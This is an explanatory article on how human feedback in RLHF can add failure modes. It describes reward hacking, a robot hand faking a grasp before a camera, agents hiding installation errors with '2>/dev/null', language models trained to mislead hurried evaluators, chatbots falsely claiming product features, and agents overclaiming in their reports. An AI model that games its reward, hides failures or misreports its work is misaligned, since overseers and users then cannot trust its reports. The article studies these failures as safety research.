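# When human involvement in training adds failure modes rather than removing them

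## What is human input to training meant to fix, and when does it add a failure?

Human input to training is anything a person shows, judges or corrects that changes what an AI system learns. Much of the research on it is in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the outcome a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do or say. The true objective is what the designers want from the policy, whether or not anyone can measure it. Designers write the reward function to try to express the true objective in code, which is harder than it seems.

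Erdem Biyik, a graduate student at Stanford, wanted a robot arm to pick up a cylinder and keep it raised. He specified that the hand must be closed, that the cylinder must be above a certain height, and that the hand must be at the same height as the cylinder. The robot rolled the cylinder to the table's edge, knocked it upward and closed its fist in the air beside it, briefly meeting all three conditions, according to Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019). Biyik had not specified that the cylinder should be inside the hand, which people wouldn't usually think to tell another person.

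Researchers call this reward hacking, and the cylinder is a mild case. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite two more examples from earlier work. A simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table slid the whole table. A simulated car rewarded for high speed spun in tight circles instead of driving down the road. More training would only have made the car better at spinning. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes a policy towards high reward. As it rises, the policy becomes more likely to exploit a gap between the reward and the true objective.

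Games hide the difficulty of specifying an objective because they come with a score, which a task like answering someone's email lacks. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that for most real tasks the objective exists only in the user's intentions, which the user understands implicitly but could not write out in full. They proposed learning the reward from the user's feedback and leaving the policy to work out how to earn it. They state openly that this assumes judging an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks. For instance, checking that a route visits every point of a network exactly once is quick, but finding such a route can take a very long time. They concede that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where someone who cannot work out the answer cannot judge it either, though they think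 asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage.

### The backflip

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published the result that made the case for human input to training. To teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, they had a person watch pairs of short clips of the robot moving and pick whichever looked closer to a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time, which works out to under four seconds a choice. Meanwhile, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

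For comparison, the OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, and added small terms for joint effort and backward movement. The robot did flip, but OpenAI judged the flip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from human choices.

This experiment is loose. The researchers judged the elegance themselves, they report only one hand-written reward, and the person making the choices was one of the paper's authors, who knew exactly what the method needed. The paper behind the post has better evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also tested the method on standard simulated robots, mostly with contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. It compared their choices with error-free choices that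 a program computed from the task's real reward. Depending on the task, the human choices ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one four-legged robot, people did clearly better than the program, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. A few hours of an ordinary person's judgments could therefore replace a reward function that nobody had written. That result was new, and it is still the main argument for involving people in training.

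### What a person can do, and what the learner makes of it

Picking between clips is one of several jobs a person can have in training. The same individual may do more than one of them.

| Role | What the person gives | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | A demonstration: a recorded example of the task | Copies the actions directly, or looks for a reward under which this example beats the alternatives |
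| Rater | Judgments of outputs, as paid work; often a choice between two | Fits a reward that is higher for the chosen output |
| User | Signals from using a product, such as thumbs up or down | Raises or lowers the reward for outputs of that kind |
| Corrector | Praise, blame, a takeover or a physical push while the system is acting and learning | Changes the reward or the policy to favour the corrected behaviour over what the system was doing |

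Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers most of these kinds of data. The learner treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the person is exponentially more likely to choose an option the higher its reward. A number, β, sets how reliable the person is assumed to be. At β = 0 the choices carry no information, and as β grows the learner treats each choice as closer to proof that the chosen option was the best available.

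The set of options a person chooses from depends on their role. A rater chooses among options shown on a screen, while a demonstrator chooses among all the paths they could have taken, which nobody lists. Switching a robot off is also a choice, from which the learner infers that the person preferred what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, to what it was about to do. When someone pushes a robot's arm, the learner has to assume which other pushes were possible and how far along the path the change should spread.

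Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid on which a robot walks past a rug to a goal. A person compares two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one around it. Choosing the path around the rug rules out every reward that favours walking on it, but reveals nothing about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the same walk also rules out rewards that count against the goal and rewards for getting the rug dirty. This extra information comes from the paths the learner assumes the person rejected. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may assume the wrong set of paths and so draw the wrong conclusion from a good demonstration.

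The Stanford group ran into a similar problem when people taught a robot arm to point at a spot on the ground while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. After half an hour of demonstrations, the arm on its own avoided the obstacle but pointed straight up instead of at the spot. Palan and colleagues say that demonstrations generally carry more information, while comparisons are more accurate. Demonstrations are less accurate partly because steering a jointed arm by remote control is difficult, and partly because people do not always want a machine to behave as they do. Earlier research had found, for example, that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. The group's method used demonstrations to narrow down the possible rewards and comparisons to settle on one. In a study with 15 participants, people rated the resulting robot as better at learning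 what they wanted than one that had only demonstrations.

Companies still use human raters to build the largest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of workers the company engages through outside platforms. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has people doing similar work.

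### The RLHF loop

The method behind the backflip is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which places a reward model between the person and the policy. The reward model is trained on human judgments to predict how much people would approve of an output. In Christiano and colleagues' version, three processes run at the same time.

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
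2. Software takes pairs of clips from what the policy has been doing, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person marks one as better, calls it a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared.
3. The software adds the answer to a database (it discards pairs that the person could not compare) and refits the reward model to all the answers so far. The policy then trains on the updated predictions.

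The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, more than a person can score. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's own account of the project, estimates that the person reviewed around 0.1% of the system's behaviour. The reward model scored the rest by extrapolation. To get more from the few human answers, the team trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked the person about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

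To fit a reward to choices, the team needed a rule that connects the two. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. Write R(A) for the reward model's predictions summed over all the moments of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

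Only the difference between the sums matters. Chess ratings work similarly, with the odds of a game calculated only from the gap between the two players' points.

Suppose the robot gets halfway round in clip A and topples over in clip B, and the predicted rewards add up to 3 for A and 2 for B. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and no difference gives 50%. The reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which widens the gap between the two sums if people choose A more often than predicted and narrows it if they choose A less often.

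Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in one way, by assuming that the person answers 10% of questions at random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%. The assumption is a sensible way to treat random errors, which have no pattern and average out as answers accumulate. It doesn't correct systematic errors, which are mistakes in a consistent direction. If raters reliably prefer the wrong clip for the same reason, the formula turns that preference into reward like any other.

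Even accurate answers can lead to the wrong reward function, because many different reward functions fit the same 900 choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a known limitation that current methods often learn what correlates with approval and miss what caused it.

The method is the same for language models, except that written answers replace the clips. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents Bradley–Terry reward modelling as a step in the standard pipeline. The policy is then trained against the reward model with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, which is one way to limit optimisation pressure.

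### Added failures

Once the loop is running, the policy learns about the true objective only through what people saw and what they chose. That is enough to stop a robot from making a fist next to a cylinder, since anyone watching would mark the clip down. But it also adds a failure mode that Biyik's code did not have. In OpenAI's tests, a robot hand moved in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be holding an object.

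Human input adds a failure if the failure would be absent or rarer without it. To test this, one can keep the system, the task and the amount of training the same, and replace the human input with whatever the designers would otherwise have used, whether a hand-written reward, a program that checks the output, or no further training. The result can depend on the substitute, so a claim that human input made a system worse is incomplete unless it names one.

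A learned reward can fail when it stops receiving corrections. DeepMind's researchers found that when feedback stopped early in training, an agent playing the video game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever without winning or losing a point. This presumably would not have happened with the game's own score as the reward. But the 2017 paper reports the same behaviour in tests where a program supplied the answers from the true score, so the failure did not depend on human error. The reward model was scoring situations for which it had no answers, and the remedy was more human input, given throughout training. Leike and colleagues show a similar collapse in another Atari experiment. When an agent trained from scratch against a finished, frozen reward model, the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score fell sharply.

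A human error adds a failure, rather than just missing one, when it feeds back into what the policy learns. Suppose an inspector watches Biyik's robot from a bad angle after training has finished and mistakes its fist for a successful grasp. The inspector has missed a failure, but the robot would have made the fist anyway. If the same person makes the same mistake as a rater during training, the approval goes into the reward model, the policy earns reward for the fist, and training makes the fist more common.

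Some harm from human input is only lost performance. In the game Q*bert, the policy trained on contractors' choices never got past the first level, while one trained on a program's error-free choices eventually came near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q*bert are confusing to judge, but the human result comes from a single run, so it may partly be bad luck. A poor score in a video game has no bearing on safety, though the same shortfall in a system that brakes a car would. Whether lost performance is also a safety problem therefore depends on what the system is for as well as on what went wrong in training.

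Human input brings a net safety gain when training with it leads to fewer harmful outcomes than the same training without it, counting both the failures it removes and those it adds. The 2017 experiments did not measure this. They recorded rewards and game scores, and a policy can do well on both while failing in ways that neither reflects. An added failure does not by itself rule out a net gain. A grasping robot whose raters are occasionally fooled may still be safer than one running on Biyik's three conditions. Whether it is depends on how often people remove a failure, how often they introduce one, and how much damage each kind does.

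## How can an AI learn to look right to the people judging it?

OpenAI's simulated robot hand appeared to hold the object because it was between the object and the camera. Raters judged it from flat video, which doesn't show how far apart two things are, so a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

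OpenAI gave no figures for how often the hand did this or how well the lines worked. The case is evidence that training can produce such a trick, but we can learn little from it about how common the trick is. Even a rater paying full attention to that video could have approved the fake.

### One camera or two

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one policy grasps the object 70% of the time and visibly fails the rest of the time. A second policy never grasps the object, but 95% of the time it positions its hand so that it appears to. A rater with a single camera approves whatever looks like a grasp, and so approves the first policy 70% of the time and the second 95%. Training on those approvals would favour the second policy.

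When the rater compares one clip from each policy, the two clips look equally good or bad in 68% of pairs. The faking policy wins 89% of the remaining pairs. The camera's position causes this error, which is systematic, so collecting more comparisons only increases the reward model's confidence that the faking policy is better.

A second camera at the side would show the gap between hand and object. If the rater always checks that view, the faking policy's approval drops to zero and the honest policy keeps its 70%. An imperfect check can also be enough, because the faking policy's approval falls below 70% once the rater catches more than about 26% of the fakes.

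That threshold depends on how often the honest policy succeeds. Early in training, a policy might manage a real grasp only 20% of the time, and the rater would then have to catch 79% of the fakes before honest attempts earned more reward than faking. Faking has the greatest advantage when the task is still too hard for the policy.

Training could also find a policy that tries to grasp and fakes success when it fails. Suppose the rater catches half of all fakes. Faking then wins approval for almost half of the failed attempts, while an honest failure wins none, so the policy's approval rate rises from 70% to about 84%. To stop this, the rater has to score a caught fake lower than an honest failure. At that catch rate, the penalty has to be at least as large as the reward for an undetected fake.

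### What the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed the general case of partial observability, in which the person judging sees only part of what happened. They kept the usual RLHF method, including the Bradley–Terry rule for turning choices into rewards, except that the rater sees only an observation O(s) of the full sequence of events s, while the policy still sees everything.

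The rater in this model isn't naive. They know that they are missing something, and they form a belief about what might have happened. Write B(s′ | O(s)) for the probability that the rater gives to the sequence s′ after seeing O(s), and G(s′) for how good that sequence really is by the rater's own values. The rater judges what they see by the average over the possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

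The RLHF software, however, treats each choice as though the rater had seen s itself. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Training therefore pushes the policy to produce sequences that the rater will believe went well. Two sequences that look the same to the rater get the same reward, however different they are.

For any sequence, the rater either overestimates its value, when G_obs is above G, or underestimates it, when G_obs is below G. Average each kind of error over everything a policy does, and call the averages E⁺ (overestimation) and E⁻ (underestimation). If J is the policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value, then

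$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

The paper's main theorem follows from this. If neither the truly best policy nor the best-looking one is best by the other measure, moving from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must then grow too, which requires E⁺ to rise, E⁻ to fall, or both.

Lang and colleagues compare a policy with the truly best one. They call it deceptive inflation when the rater overestimates the policy by more (a higher E⁺) and its apparent value is also higher. They call it overjustification when the rater underestimates the policy by less (a lower E⁻) but its true value is also lower, because it gives up real value to make good work visible. In their example of overjustification, a PhD student has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest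 to plan, but spends the whole hour going over the work in detail, which leaves the advisor better informed but the student without a plan.

"Deceptive" here means that training systematically produces false beliefs in the rater because those beliefs earn reward. The term doesn't imply intent, so a policy with no representation of the rater could meet the definition, as the robot hand may have done.

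The theorem assumes that what the rater sees depends on events in a fixed way, and that the rater chooses consistently according to one unchanging set of values. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic and expect real raters to do at least as badly. They also note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly what policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it. Apparent and true value would then be equal on average, even if the rater saw nothing at all. Real raters don't know the policy, which is still changing while they judge it.

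Removing the reward model doesn't help. Lang and colleagues show that the same argument applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

### Hidden error messages

In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip on someone's computer, and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the chip. A rater judges the agent from a log of messages. After installing the drivers, the agent can either stop or try to install CUDA. The normal command logs an error if the installation fails, but the agent can add "2>/dev/null" to it, which discards error messages.

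In the paper's scoring, the agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and a further r points if it hides the failure, because the rater would rather know. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

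Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 5, and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a log that shows no failure is hiding one. The true value of a hidden failure is −9 points in total and stopping is worth 1, so the rater values such a log at 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1. A failure shown in the log is worth −4. The averages are as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Value as judged from the log |
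|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −1.0 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and already suspects them. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, this happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is how much more the rater dislikes a hidden failure than an open one. The threshold is 50% when r is 5 and rises to 100% when r is zero, at which point RLHF selects the hiding agent unless the rater is certain that it is hiding errors.

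Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. If r stays at 5 but CUDA succeeds only 30% of the time and the rater's suspicion rises to 60%, stopping becomes the best choice, with a true value of 1 point against 0.5 for an open attempt. But stopping leaves the same silent log as a hidden failure, so the suspicious rater values it at −5. RLHF therefore picks the open attempt even though it usually fails, a behavior called overjustification.

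In another of the paper's examples, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal command logs nothing about NumPy if it succeeds, while a "verbose" option prints a long report that the rater would rather not read. If the rater doubts that silence means success, RLHF picks the verbose option. If the rater trusts silence, RLHF picks an agent that installs Python and stops, since its log looks exactly like a quiet success. With a 90% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for the long report, RLHF switches from the verbose agent to the one that stops when the rater is 70% sure that silence means success. RLHF never picks quiet installation, which is what the rater wants, at any level of trust, because stopping avoids the risk of a visible error.

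Lang and colleagues trained policies in both of these small worlds using simulated raters. The behaviour switched where the formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the mathematics, but the worlds have only a handful of states, and the trick was an available action from the start. A real system has to come across a trick before training can reinforce it.

### Hurried readers and programmers

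*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether language models learn to look right to the people judging them. It compares what people approved with what was correct, using two tasks whose right answers could be looked up.

One task was reading comprehension. Each question had two possible answers and was about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The team hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They got the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

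The other task was programming. Ten college students in computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a stated problem. They could write their own tests and run the program on them. A full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined whether the program was correct.

Both models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. For reading, the team trained the policy against two reward models in separate runs. One, specific to the task, was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. The other, a general one, was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the policy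 for passing the two easiest tests.

The evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which outputs came from before training and which came from after. A false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator calls correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
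| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance. They didn't put in less effort. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

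The evaluators' comments help explain how they went wrong. Before training, the reading model often made up evidence that had nothing to do with its answer, or began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, it still made up evidence, but the evidence fitted its answer. In an argument about open-access journals, it fabricated economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. In programming, one wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators often caught the untrained model's wrong programs with their first test.

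Programs written after training were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which pushed evaluators towards relying on tests. Training can make output harder to read even without human judgment, though. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that training a model only to get solutions right also made its solutions harder for people to follow.

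In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training the same models on true correctness instead of a reward that imitated people, then having evaluators judge 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and false positives increased much less than with the original reward. If that is right, the imperfect reward caused most of the extra misleading, and so added a failure compared with a perfect check. But most real tasks have no perfect check, which is why people judge them. Also, the reward in the programming half of the experiment came from two tests written in advance, so that half is about checks as weak as a person's rather than about human choices.

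### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiment. They had planned to build on it, and reran the original code with the general reward model. They first noticed that their trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published pre-RLHF starting model picked B for 88.5% of questions.

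The cause seemed to be that the policy couldn't see most of each story. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, around a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened passages to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged that the shortened one lacked enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of examples. In those cases, the policy could only guess and make its guess sound good.

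Both reward models in the reading task were worse off, because they never received the story. They scored the policy's argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could not have told a plausible false quotation from a real one.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup. They gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in far more text, and had the policy reason in steps before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at around 50%, the level expected from guessing. Reward rose with accuracy, so the policy was now earning its reward at least partly by answering correctly.

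They also tested the new model with the old faults put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected when the policy can't see the story. But it no longer fell as reward rose, as it had when they reproduced the original setup. This fits poorly with their summary, which blames the reward hacking they saw entirely on the missing text. The comparison shows that the text matters a great deal for whether the policy learns to answer correctly, but not how much of the original decline came from the older model or the way it was prompted.

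Their rerun also covers only one of the three setups, and they didn't repeat the human study, so the 72% figure measures correctness and doesn't directly measure whether people would have been fooled less. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which was a lot for an academic group. In programming, they found milder faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

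The original authors stand by their work in their reply. They say that cutting text is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford the long inputs that the largest laboratories use. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They consider intention a matter of degree, and accept that people may disagree about whether the misleading behaviour counts as unintended.

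The point about hurried people is reasonable, but it describes a different experiment from the one most readers thought they were reading about. The paper presented its pipeline as standard. An appendix table leaves the passage out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, and the policy did receive a shortened passage. Even a careful reader couldn't have worked out from the table that the reward model had no passage. A person with three minutes and the passage can also look up at least one quotation, which this reward model couldn't do.

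The critics did not dispute that people with the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after training than before. So training against a reward model that couldn't see the story produced arguments that also fooled people who had the full story but only a short time to read it. This is more worrying than fooling the reward model alone, since people were supposed to be the better check. But the size of the effect is not a sound estimate for ordinary RLHF, because the reward model lacked information it needed, like the people judging the robot hand through a single camera. Giving the reward model the story supplied that information, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has happened in commercial products, though there the cause was user feedback.

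### Later tests with people

An experiment with shoppers comes closer to measuring harm. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, while the customer could see at most the prices. A customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution, for example, would have to ask which ones had it. Ordinary RLHF rewarded the chatbot according to how satisfied the customer was at the end of the conversation, before the customer found out what they had bought.

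The team compared this with a chatbot trained on ratings the customer gave after learning whether the product met their needs. They recruited 200 people online. Each person used one of the two chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated it twice, once before learning the outcome and once after.

| Chatbot's training | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | True value to the shopper |
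|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

At first, people liked the two chatbots about equally. The true value was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. Shoppers using the ordinary RLHF chatbot averaged below 0, so they would have been better off buying nothing. Knowing the outcome gives raters a second source of evidence, because once they know what the product was really like, they can no longer reward a false promise about it.

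The human participants judged only the finished chatbots. During training, a larger language model played the customer and supplied all the ratings. The human study also didn't include a chatbot from before RLHF, so on its own it shows that the timing of feedback matters, but it doesn't show that RLHF made the chatbot worse. The evidence for that comes from the team's simulations, in which satisfaction rose during training while true value fell.

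*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the RLHF chatbot more closely by controlling the information it had about the cheapest product. When it had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% after. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. To test whether RLHF had just confused the model, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and recorded the probability it gave each answer. After RLHF, these estimates stayed much more accurate than its claims to customers. The chatbot still had the information, but training had weakened the link between that information and what it told people.

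*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that where extra training made models more persuasive, it tended to make them less accurate. The developers were deliberately training for persuasion, so this isn't a case of raters rewarding it by accident. But the result does suggest that training models to convince people can make them less accurate, even on subjects people already have opinions about.

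By 2026 the bigger gap was in what people could see of the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software and then report back. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on jobs that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. A rater who reads only the report would give such a run the same mark as a thorough one. The study tested agents after training, so it can't show whether human ratings taught them to do this.

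*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that agents in role-playing and online shopping tasks already behaved deceptively to some extent before additional training. Reinforcement learning for task success, where the rater didn't see the agent's whole history, then raised the deception rate to nearly 100%. The researchers' own training method brought it close to zero. In the role-playing task, the resulting agent always admitted its mistakes and got a low score from the reward model for doing so. A developer choosing between the two agents by that score would pick the deceptive one.

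Showing raters more information helps only if they look at the part that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They could run tests and inspect the results, and did, but they often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. If such ratings were used to train a reward model, a confident but mistaken approval would be indistinguishable from a correct one.

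Better displays may not be enough to help people judge an agent's work accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), based partly on work at Microsoft Research, found that people missed small but important errors when they read through an agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

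## What do raters' mistakes and biases do to the reward an AI learns?

Even raters who can see everything sometimes pick the worse output because they misread a question, get tired, or give credit for something irrelevant to quality, such as the length of an answer. The damage to the learned reward depends on how often they are wrong, but even more on whether their mistakes are biased in the same direction.

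### Coin flips and length bonuses

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer 10% of questions at random. If a careful rater would pick output A over output B with probability p, a rater who answers randomly one time in ten picks A with probability 0.9p + 0.05, because they judge carefully 90% of the time and pick A in half of the remaining cases. An 80% preference falls to 77%, and a 55% preference to 54.5%. Both move towards 50% without crossing it, so raters still pick the better output more often.

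A's lead over 50% shrinks by a tenth. The number of answers needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of that lead, so the team needs about 23% more answers. If half of all answers were coin flips, it would need four times as many as it would with none.

Now suppose raters always judge carefully but add 1.5 points to any long answer without realising it. A short correct answer is worth 1 point and a long wrong one is worth 0. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, unbiased raters would pick the correct answer 73% of the time. With the bonus, the wrong answer scores half a point higher and wins 62% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 53% to 72%. After 10,000, it runs from 61% to 63%, so the extra data makes the estimate more precise but still ranks the wrong answer first.

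Allowing for random answers makes this slightly worse. Software that assumes 10% of answers are random will treat the observed 62% as a diluted version of a stronger preference, and infer that careful raters favour the wrong answer 64% of the time. The team can't tell from the choices alone that the bonus is a mistake, so they need another source of truth, such as answers they already know to be correct.

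### People against a perfect oracle

In video games, a program can give error-free answers by reading the score. Christiano and colleagues compared contractors' answers with those of such a program, which they call an oracle. The contractors answered 5,500 questions on each Atari game. Their answers usually worked as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle answers. The contractors' answers did worst against the oracle's on Q\*bert.

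The researchers suggest three reasons for the shortfall. Contractors made mistakes, those on the same training run judged inconsistently with one another, and they worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow range of game situations. Better scheduling could fix the uneven pace, which has nothing to do with anyone's judgment. The paper doesn't measure how much each reason contributed.

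Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that their contractors gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. A 10% error rate is equivalent to flipping a coin for 20% of questions. By the inverse-square rule, a set of close comparisons with that error rate is worth about as much as an error-free set 36% smaller. That is near the 40% from the year before, but the match is only suggestive because the two studies used different training methods and the rule is approximate.

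Ibarz and colleagues isolated the effect of such mistakes by making the oracle err at various rates. At the rates they had seen in people, performance hardly suffered in most games but fell badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so few comparisons carry any information and each wrong one matters more. Random error is therefore harmless only when there are enough informative answers to outweigh it.

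Across nine games, agents trained on the contractors' feedback did better than those trained on the oracle's only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most others, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes couldn't explain all of this, as the contractors had also often rewarded something other than points. Raters had done the same in 2017, with better results.

| Task | What raters favoured | Result compared with the oracle |
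|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2017 | Standing upright, as instructed | Better |
| Enduro, a racing game, 2017 | Any progress towards overtaking | Better |
| Pong and Breakout, 2018 | Hitting the ball, ahead of scoring | Worse, because dropping the ball could earn an easy hit at the restart |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2018 | Staying alive, which the game doesn't score | Worse, because the policy became passive |

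All four are systematic departures from the official score. The departure helped in Enduro because a car driving at random almost never overtakes, so the score alone gives a beginner nothing to learn from. It hurt in Pong and Breakout because there was an easier way to get hits than playing well. Each human result comes from a single training run, so the size of any one difference is uncertain. Whether the contractors were wrong about Montezuma's Revenge is also debatable, since most players want to avoid dying.

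### Biases in ratings of text

Chatbot answers have no official score, so biases in rating them are harder to catch. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced one such bias, a preference for longer answers, from the ratings to the finished model. The paper used 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, which OpenAI had collected for a system called WebGPT. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that equals a bonus of only 0.23 points, and some of it may be deserved because a longer answer can be more informative.

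Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on raters' comparisons of answers. It agreed with the raters on 61.5% of test comparisons, not much better than always guessing that they preferred the longer answer. Among answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training a policy against this reward model increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

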